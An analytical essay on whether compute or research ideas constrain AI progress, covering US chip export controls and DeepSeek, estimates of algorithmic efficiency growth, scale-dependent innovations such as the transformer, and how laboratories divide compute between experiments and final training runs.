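The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese researchers can still read the same papers as everyone else, and the country has plenty of able engineers. The controls therefore come close to a natural experiment, since they change one input and leave the others roughly as they were. Chinese laboratories should keep up if ideas and talent matter most, and fall behind if chips do.

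DeepSeek is the main example used to argue that ideas and talent rival compute as constraints on AI development. In May 2024 it priced its V2 model at one yuan per million tokens, which ChinaTalk put at about a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. An early version of its R1 model then beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes the company's 2025 breakthrough as proof that Chinese companies could compete with Silicon Valley despite export controls and fewer computing resources.

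Chinese developers mostly complain about chips. Liang said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. In 2026, according to investor meeting minutes reported by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he traced every difference between China and the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. He said the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, compared with tens of billions for China's most advanced models. Even all of DeepSeek's new funding, more than $7 billion, would not have paid for training a model of that size.

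Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg could not verify the posts about the meeting. Liang was also speaking to investors whose money would buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. But others say much the same in public. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated at the Beijing conference that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He said that American companies put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute just to meet delivery commitments.

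Lin also saw an advantage in scarcity. He thought companies with plenty of chips use some of them for useless training runs and have little reason to do the hard work of fitting algorithms and hardware together. If he is right, some of DeepSeek's efficiency results from the controls, and American laboratories could find similar savings if they had to.

### How far behind the followers are

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough measure of China's progress. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis by J. Edwards and L. Emberson that puts the gap at four months. DeepSeek's own estimate in the minutes is a lag of 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies. Tang Jie warned in January that the gap might be widening, because the success of open models makes Chinese developers feel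 good while most American models remain closed.

These figures measure slightly different things. The best open model at any time may not be DeepSeek's, and a lab can match a leader's benchmark scores but still be behind on work the benchmarks don't cover.

The choice between them matters a great deal for how impressive DeepSeek's efficiency is. The minutes claim that it achieved results comparable to those of American companies with about a twentieth of their compute. But a follower should need less compute anyway. The leaders reached its level some time ago, with smaller training runs, and methods have improved since. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, a laboratory that follows *t* years behind needs only this share of the leaders' present compute:

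$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{(5 \times 3)^t}$$

| Lag behind the leaders | Share of their compute needed |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 51% |
| 4 months | 41% |
| 6 months | 26% |
| 12 months | 7% |
| 18 months | 2% |

A developer with a twentieth of the compute would lag by about 13 months, close to the lower end of DeepSeek's own estimate. The lag would be 16 months if efficiency grew only twofold a year, and 11 months if it grew sixfold. On these figures, DeepSeek is about as efficient as any competent follower with access to current methods. If it were only four months behind with a twentieth of the compute, it would be about eight times as efficient as such a follower.

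The same calculation suggests why DeepSeek's leadership wants more chips. The company hopes to cut its lag to between three and six months. Without unusually good algorithms, it would need between a quarter and a half of the leaders' compute, or 5 to 10 times its present share.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many chips it has. The minutes give a figure equivalent to 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most delivered in the previous two months. But in 2024 the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek already had access to more than 50,000 chips of that generation through the hedge fund that owns it. If Patel was right, DeepSeek's early models are much weaker evidence that a laboratory can do without large numbers of chips.

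The controls have not cut China off from Nvidia chips either. Nvidia at first sold slightly weaker chips, the A800 and H800, which stayed legal for about a year. Allen testified to Congress that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in that period exceeded $9 billion. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on recent Nvidia hardware, which they access through partners abroad. A Chinese press report summarised in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) describes large companies buying restricted Nvidia chips directly. So the experiment compares laboratories with many chips to laboratories that have fewer and pay more for them.

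Those who emphasise ideas can therefore cite what DeepSeek built, while those who emphasise hardware can cite what it says it could not build. Either way, the Chinese evidence shows that good researchers can get much more out of a fixed number of chips, and that a laboratory with far less compute can stay within about a year and a half of the leaders.

The Chinese example is much weaker evidence about whether laboratories can lead with little compute. Yao thinks that Chinese teams can often improve on a new approach with very few chips, but that they have yet to show they can originate one. He blames a reluctance to take risks as well as the difficulty of making advanced chips, so even this weakness may not be due to hardware alone. Chinese laboratories have also had American results to follow, many of them from experiments they could not have run themselves. No laboratory would have that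 help if all of them had a twentieth of their present compute.

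## How algorithmic progress is measured and how much of it depends on scale

The comparison between DeepSeek and its American competitors assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The rate would matter even more if the stock of chips were fixed, because progress could then come only from better methods and better data. Researchers cannot observe this rate directly, so they infer it from the compute that different models needed to reach the same performance. Their estimates for language models range from about 1.6 times a year to about 60 times a year.

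### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The simplest method starts with a fixed level of performance. For each year, the researcher finds the model that reached this level with the least training compute, plots the amount on a logarithmic scale and draws a straight line through the points. The slope is the rate of progress. If the least compute falls from *F*₀ to *F*ₜ over *t* years, efficiency has grown each year by a factor of

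$$\left(\frac{F_0}{F_t}\right)^{1/t}$$

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked how much compute was needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy that AlexNet reached in 2012 on ImageNet, the standard test. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less, which means efficiency had doubled roughly every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

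Researchers often have to fit the line to very few points, which can produce absurd results. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of about 244 million times (5^12) a year. The gap more plausibly reflects a difference between the two companies than a month of progress.

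This method also measures efficiency only at the chosen level. AlexNet was tiny by today's standards, and a change that saves some share of compute at that size may save a different share in a run a million times larger.

### Fitting a trend to many models

Statistical studies use all the models for which there is data, not just the cheapest ones. They take a scaling law like Chinchilla's and add a term for the passage of time, so that the same model size and amount of data give a lower loss each year:

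$$\text{loss} = L_0 + \frac{P}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-at} + \frac{Q}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-bt}$$

Here *N* and *D* are again parameters and training tokens, and *t* is the year. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. After one year, a developer can reach the same loss with *e*^(*a*/α) times fewer parameters and *e*^(*b*/β) times less data. Since training compute is about 6*ND*, the compute needed falls by the product of these two factors.

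*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used a model of this general type to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on ImageNet halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. It also estimated that better algorithms had contributed about as much to progress as more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and others, 2024), which used data from 2012 to 2023, estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three.

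The fit assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this assumption can distort the estimate of progress. Suppose a laboratory chooses to use less data because its methods are unusually good. Its models will do well despite their small datasets, so the fit will underestimate β, which measures how much data helps. Estimating progress involves dividing by β, so the estimate will be too high.

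*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates β at about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. Whitfill says that, on a first pass, the paper could be overstating the growth rate about ninefold. Growth of 2.7-fold a year would then fall to about 12% a year. Ho calls this objection potentially devastating for his own paper. But the two values of β could differ for other reasons, and the method could instead understate growth if the laboratories with the best methods have the largest datasets. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the method gave 93% when better methods were paired with less data and 16.5% when they were paired with more.

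Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this by estimating the effect of compute separately. Their measure of capability comes from the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different scale, and they relate it to training compute *F* by

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

They first estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. Members of a family differ in compute but share the same algorithms and data, so better methods can't explain the differences between them. The average *k* was 0.168. They then calculated *b*, the part of capability that compute does not explain, for each model at the frontier and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same increase from compute alone, a developer would need

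$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

times as much. The result is very sensitive to *k*. The Llama 2 family alone gives a *k* of 0.20 and a rate of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20 times a year. Across the three families, the range runs from 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that better methods leave *k* unchanged, so that they help small and large runs equally. Ho and colleagues note that they didn't have enough data to test this.

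### Catching up and moving the frontier

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the increase in what the best model could do with a given amount of compute.

Catching up is easier, partly because a developer can use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, and took only 3% as much compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist first. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but it does not let a developer whose largest training run used 10^25 FLOP get a more capable model from another 10^25 FLOP.

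Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated catch-up progress between 2023 and 2025. For each of many capability levels, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with the least training compute. The median slope was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the slopes was nearly 60-fold. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
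|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark capability at the frontier | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, listed by Epoch AI | Catch-up, overall guess | 20× | 2× to 200× |

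Comparing DeepSeek with the American leaders measures catch-up, so a threefold annual rate may be too low. At 16-fold a year, a follower with a twentieth of the leaders' compute would lag by about eight months instead of 13. DeepSeek estimates its own lag at 12 to 18 months, which would then mean it is less efficient than a typical follower. The frontier rate matters more for the argument about automated research on fixed hardware, because copying existing models can't take the whole field beyond them.

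Ho's best guess is that all software progress, including post-training, amounts to about a 10-fold gain a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He finds this hard to reconcile with the broadly similar designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. They came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual growth would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient. He suggests that much of the measured gain came from better data, and that some design changes improve efficiency far more in large training runs than in small ones.

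### An idea that is worth more in a larger run

Suppose that loss falls with compute as *C*^−0.05 under an old method and as *C*^−0.06 under a new one. Compute is in units of a small reference run, in which the two methods give the same loss. To match what the new method achieves with compute *C*, the old method needs an amount *C*′ such that

$$(C')^{-0.05} = C^{-0.06}, \quad \text{so} \quad C' = C^{1.2}$$

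The ratio of the old requirement to the new one is the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\frac{C'}{C} = C^{0.2}$$

The new method saves no compute at the reference size, but it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4 in a run 1,000 times larger and by a factor of 16 in a run a million times larger. An ordinary improvement that halves the compute needed in a small run would also halve it in a large one.

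If a laboratory adopts the new method and then increases its training compute fivefold each year, its advantage over the old method will grow by 38% a year, even if its researchers make no further algorithmic improvements. An outsider who compared its models with older ones would measure steady algorithmic progress.

### Testing the innovations

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the historical trend. Earlier estimates implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but they counted any improvement that added compute didn't explain as algorithmic progress. Gundlach's team began with ablation experiments, in which they removed or reversed one component of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach a fixed loss.

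Most of the gains were small. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent each word's position in the text, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. A newer activation function, the simple operation that each neuron applies to its input, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Changes to the learning rate schedule, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, gave a gain of less than 5%. A few changes came close to a factor of two, including moving a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range.

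The gains from separate improvements also did not multiply. When the team reversed four improvements at once to recreate something like the original 2017 transformer, the measured gain was only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the separate results. The researchers compare reversing a single improvement in a modern model to putting a Model T Ford engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the original car, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

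They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a type of network common in language modeling before 2017 that reads text one token at a time. In runs of about 10^15 FLOP, all the tested innovations together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain. The total rose to about 76-fold when they added other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. That left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

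To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell as *C*^−0.093 for the transformer and *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM. By the same algebra as in the example, the transformer's advantage grows as about *C*^0.39, or 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so later refinements had little effect on how it scales.

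Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's also helps more in larger runs, because Kaplan's split between model size and data becomes more lopsided as compute grows. Under Gundlach's formula, the gain from switching is a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 18 at 10^24 FLOP.

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the 2023 frontier. The table's last column gives each change's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

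| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's allocation | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations with a constant gain | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year and is lower than the older estimate by a factor of 6.5. Progress was much slower for developers who kept to small models. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement the team expects from Moore's law over a decade.

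The result also makes the rate of progress depend on the starting point. Suppose a series of ever larger transformers all use the same mixture-of-experts design, which Gundlach's team assumes halves the compute needed at any size. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. Someone who measures against an old enough method could therefore report rapid progress long after researchers had stopped finding anything new.

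Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of these figures to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved with no growth in compute. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, compared with every 7 months with the actual growth in compute. Most of that slower improvement would still have come from the one-off switch to transformers.

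### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Ho says the largest LSTM runs used less than about 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures require extrapolating the measured trend across five orders of magnitude. The final experiments took three days on eight old chips. If the curves still matched the data at 10^16 FLOP, a 25% smaller difference between the two exponents would reduce the total gain from 3,360-fold to 485-fold, and a 25% larger difference would raise it to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes would account for most of the gain in either case.

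The comparison is also uncertain because LSTMs might have done better with as much tuning as transformers have had. Developers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, while hardly anyone has tried to scale LSTMs. In an earlier case, researchers long believed that an older training algorithm was much worse for transformers than its successor, until someone found settings that closed most of the gap.

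Other evidence suggests that the share of progress that depends on scale could be larger than Gundlach's team found. They counted mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain was larger and increased with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

The direction of the transformer result also seems fairly reliable, since the fits are tight within the range the team measured. The exact share at the frontier is much less certain. Measuring that share would require LSTM runs thousands of times larger, and no developer has a commercial reason to pay for them.

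### Better data

Gundlach's team trained all its models on samples of the same text collection, so the experiments could not detect gains from better data. The team took a rough factor of three for those gains from other studies. In *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that compute doesn't explain, because so much of it comes from data. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages, but they now process the text heavily, add model-written text, and tailor the data to the tasks they want a model to do well.

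In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han measured how much better data and better model designs each contributed to progress. They took a public model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained the designs on the datasets in different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. They could not compare losses across different datasets, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

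The two factors would multiply to 44, but changing both produced a measured gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The compute savings from the two sources therefore overlap a great deal, as they did in Gundlach's experiments. Patel and Han describe the sources as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but this holds for the scores and not for the compute savings.

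The 12-fold gain may not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so its training text has to be chosen carefully, while a large model can still benefit from a lot of mediocre text. Filtering also shrinks the dataset, which is a serious problem for a developer that already can't find enough text. Forethought cites a study that found filtering to be harmful once there is enough compute. If so, part of the progress in data helps less at the frontier, whereas the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

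Patel and Han also think that the benchmark comparison undervalues work on model design. Much of that work was meant to stop large runs from failing, for instance when the numbers inside the network grow out of control. Small runs rarely have these problems, so these improvements save hardly any compute there, but a frontier run may be impossible without them.

Ho nevertheless observes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote, even though training compute grew little. Better data explains this improvement, but scale cannot, because a method that becomes more valuable only as runs get larger should have added little that year.

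### Whether growing compute causes algorithmic progress

If most of the measured gain depends on scale, it is tempting to conclude that growth in compute causes algorithmic progress, and that progress would stop without it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which this is true. The usual model multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency. Their alternative multiplies it by whichever of the two is smaller:

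$$\text{capability} = \min(\text{efficiency},\ \text{compute}) \times \text{compute}$$

Cunningham and colleagues describe a limiting case in which a laboratory with 100 units of compute and an efficiency of 10 has a capability of 1,000. Better algorithms can raise its efficiency to 100 and its capability to 10,000, but after that, new algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more compute. They ask why the real world differs from this case, though they think Gundlach's work shows conclusively that the usual model is wrong.

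The efficiency gain from the transformer depended on both the idea, which dates from 2017, and compute, whose growth made the idea more valuable every year. A laboratory that kept using LSTMs would have gained no efficiency from larger runs. One that adopted the transformer but never trained anything larger than 10^15 FLOP would have gained less than tenfold, instead of several hundredfold. The credit can't sensibly be divided between the two, because most of the gain disappears if either is missing.

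A freeze on compute would therefore stop the measured progress that comes from old ideas gaining value with scale, but researchers could still make progress by finding new ideas. In the earlier example, the 38% annual gain would end at once, though the laboratory would keep the 16-fold advantage it already had at a million units of compute. If its researchers then found another idea that improved the exponent by the same proportion, they would immediately get a further gain of about 16-fold. Forethought concludes that scale dependence could either lower or raise the progress one expects on fixed hardware. Past rates overstate what researchers achieved without more compute, but present training runs are so large that many ideas that would have been worthless in small runs may now be useful.

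That second possibility is speculative, since nobody knows how many such ideas exist, but some data support the downward correction. For pre-training, a reasonable reading is that about half of the measured growth rate needed growing compute, though the share could be much higher or lower.

No comparable estimate exists for post-training. Gundlach's study stops in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Ho and a co-author estimated that the gain from these models on some benchmarks was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, though the models also use much more compute for inference. Forethought expects the reinforcement learning behind them to depend on scale as well. A model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reward its successes, and small models often solve too few. But no one has measured how the gain changes with compute, and some of it may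 come from better practice tasks, which researchers could keep improving without more chips.

Like the transformer, a new idea may improve compute efficiency several hundredfold at the frontier but only slightly in a small test. A laboratory that can run only small tests may therefore discard it.

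## How experiments turn compute into better algorithms

A laboratory can test an idea at several model sizes, see how the benefit changes, and project the trend to the size of its next large model. How much compute research needs depends largely on how accurate these projections are.

### One idea's path to the final run

Suppose a laboratory plans to use 10^26 FLOP for its next final run, and a researcher there proposes a change to the transformer. She first trains two small models, one with the change and one without, using 10^19 FLOP for each. An H100 at its peak rate would take about three hours per model. Her team then repeats the comparison at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, a series that developers call a ladder. The eight runs use 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP in total, or 0.02% of the final run, and the largest pair accounts for 90% of that total. Trying five learning rates for every model would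 raise the total to 0.1% of the final run.

The team calculates the compute-equivalent gain at each size. The table shows this gain for two hypothetical ideas. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gain from idea A shrinks by 20% and the gain from idea B grows by 50%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from idea A | Gain from idea B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 10^20 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
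| 10^21 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 10^26 (projected) | 0.4 | 8.5 |

After the first trial, A looks excellent and B looks harmful, since B's gain of 0.5 means it needs twice the compute. In the final run, however, A would more than double the compute needed, and B would cut it by a factor of more than eight.

The projection is less certain than the measurements. If each measured gain has a typical error of 10%, the projected gain has a typical error of about 25%, even if the trend continues unchanged. The trend may also bend somewhere in the four orders of magnitude between the top of the ladder and the final run. A pair of runs at 10^24 FLOP would cover half that range but take 90 times as much compute as the whole ladder.

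An idea can improve results in small runs but fail in large ones for several reasons. It may supply something that a larger model learns without help. It may work only with settings tuned on small models, or make long runs unstable. It may require so much communication between chips that it slows down a large cluster.

If the projection looks good, the team tests the change together with the others planned for the next model, because their gains often overlap. The lab may then do a few larger trial runs, which Epoch AI says developers often call derisking runs, before committing its main cluster for months.

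Researchers are less able to extrapolate in post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, explains that the theory of reinforcement learning is less developed, so the team had to run several experiments to find the best settings for each base model. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to instability.

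### How laboratories divide their compute

Each ladder costs little, but laboratories spend far more on experiments in total than on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same comparison for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), which disclosed their compute spending when they went public.

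| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI used about 10 times as much compute to develop its models as it used for their final training runs. Researchers used to expect a much lower ratio. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) assumed it was between 1.2 and 4.

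These are shares of spending, and experiments probably get fewer FLOP per dollar, because chips sit idle between runs and while researchers fix bugs. If experiments were half as efficient as final runs, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 18% of its FLOP. The figures for the Chinese companies also depend on guesses about chip prices and how fully the companies used their chips. Without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain, MiniMax's share could be as low as 12%.

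Open projects provide more direct evidence because their developers count chip-hours. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that building the Olmo 3 models took 8.34 million GPU-hours, with 82% going to development and 18% to final runs. For its earlier models, the team had split compute about evenly between the two. Morrison and colleagues attribute the change to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the compute in pre-training but more than 90% in every stage of post-training. These figures exclude another 4.9 million GPU-hours used to generate synthetic data on weaker chips.

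### What the rest of the compute pays for

According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI uses the compute that doesn't go to final training runs for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that it never releases. No one outside the company knows the proportions. OpenAI separates "training" from "research" compute in its accounts, but Epoch AI doesn't know how it distinguishes the two. The $5 billion estimate also relies on a projection for the last quarter of 2024 and on the assumption that OpenAI spread its research compute costs over two years.

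The most detailed breakdown of compute use comes from Kyutai, a French laboratory that shared the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a spoken conversation model. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) found that final training took less than 4% of the compute. Designing and tuning the model took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and tests for the published paper and the release 11%.

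Kyutai used about 40 times the compute of the final run to develop Moshi's main model, which had few precedents, but only 6.5 times for the ordinary language model that Moshi was built on. Companies that follow others should therefore need fewer experiments than the leaders, because they know which ideas worked. MiniMax's higher share of compute for final runs fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Epoch AI concludes that these developers still need to use compute for experiments, even when they can draw on other companies' ideas.

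A few large runs also used most of the compute for Kyutai's Moshi. About 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute, averaging more than 50 times as much per run as the rest. If Kyutai had lost half its chips, it could have kept nearly all its small trials but would have had to give up many of its large runs. A shortage of compute at a laboratory like this limits how thoroughly researchers can check and refine ideas much more than it limits how many they can try on a small scale.

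The split also suggests how much laboratories value each use of their chips. OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final runs in 2024 by cutting its other research compute by about 11%. It didn't, presumably because it expected to lose more from running fewer experiments than it would gain from larger final runs, although a shortage of time or suitable clusters could also explain the choice. This is good evidence that experiments are valuable, but it doesn't show that more chips would help research more than additional researchers would.

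All of these figures cover 2025 or earlier. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI divides that money. Cunningham and colleagues say that one of the biggest gaps in the evidence is how laboratories divide their research budgets.

### Advances that work only at scale

If the best ideas showed their value only in large runs, small trials would be a poor guide and research would need a lot of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) examines this by separating compute-independent advances, which give similar gains at low and high compute, from compute-dependent advances, which give large gains at high compute but little benefit, or even harm, at low compute.

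One study classified seven advances as compute-dependent or compute-independent, mostly using published results. The compute-dependent advances include the transformer, with an estimated gain of 20 to 50 times, and mixture-of-experts, with 7 to 11 times. The compute-independent advances include rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Each gave a gain of about 1.7 times.

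The team then trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, to test five of the advances. Two of them, sparse attention and multi-query attention, reduce the computation or memory needed for attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate words to one another. A third, FlashAttention, does the same calculation as ordinary attention but uses the chip's memory more efficiently.

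| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and the larger one only slightly worse, as the classification predicts. But the gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so these methods may also depend on scale, working better in smaller models. The results are also hard to interpret. At the larger size, both compute-dependent methods ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which is inconsistent with their reported gains below 1. The runs also stopped at 50,000 steps, while full training takes about 600,000.

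Henry Josephson, who worked on the study, drew a stronger conclusion in a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter. He argued that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent advances account for "perhaps ~99%" of the total gain. That share looks too high, because if the gains in the published table multiply, compute-dependent advances account for 86% to 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale. They would still account for most of the gain. Josephson infers that a shortage of compute would make it harder to achieve a software intelligence explosion, in which better software keeps speeding up AI progress on fixed hardware.

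### Finding an idea in a small run

One commenter on Josephson's post objected that an idea may be most valuable in a large run and still be easy to find in a small one. The transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention first appeared in papers whose runs used about 10^19 FLOP, roughly ten million times less than a frontier run. Sanderson and colleagues themselves write that researchers may often find compute-dependent advances in small experiments.

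The commenter thinks researchers need gains that change predictably with scale, even if the gains are small or negative in the first trial. Idea B in the table above would pass this test, because its gain grows steadily from one rung to the next. Sometimes researchers don't need a large run. For example, multi-query attention helps mainly by reducing the memory a model needs while generating text, and an engineer can calculate that saving on paper. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute.

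The objection succeeds against the claim that researchers need large runs to find the best ideas, but it is weaker against the claim that they need large runs to validate those ideas. In 2017, a laboratory with results from many small trials could not have known which idea would still help at a million times the scale. We remember the transformer because it kept working, and we have forgotten most of the ideas that looked equally good at the time but failed at larger scales. The commenter also accepts that the unpublished methods of today's laboratories may be much less predictable, and expects that the same researchers with a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast.

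### What individual innovations have cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it adds up the compute used for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The last column of the table converts these totals into the time one H100 would need at its peak rate.

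| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 11 hours |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 27 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 7 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3 years |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 5 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 12 years |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. These are mostly better ways to carry out the same calculation, so nobody had to train a model to check that the result was as good. Some still needed a large cluster for a short time, because a method for coordinating thousands of chips is hard to test on eight. Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and concludes that limits on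 compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the papers built on, and later tests at larger scale. Moshi gives a rough idea of how much this omits. Final runs and the tests for the paper and release made up about 15% of its compute, so a count based on the publication would have missed about six-sevenths of the total. Multiplying the figure for multi-token prediction by seven gives 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, still only 3% of a 10^26 FLOP final run. The correction could be larger for other methods, and Barnett's list includes no secret methods from closed laboratories or post-training methods.

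Among algorithmic innovations that took more than negligible compute to develop, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year. The compute used in frontier training runs grew about fivefold a year, so developing an innovation took a shrinking share of a frontier run. If researchers needed to test ideas near the frontier, the two should have grown at similar rates. But Barnett expects the median innovation of this kind to take 10^24 FLOP by 2028 if the trend continues, and strict limits on compute might then slow progress.

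Each successful idea takes little compute, but OpenAI and other laboratories can still need large research budgets because they also test many ideas that fail, tune the ones that work, and repeat much of this for every training stage. They could save some of that compute by choosing ideas better. Barnett notes that his figures reflect what researchers used when chips were fairly plentiful, and that they might have managed with less.

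### A forecast that depends on experiments

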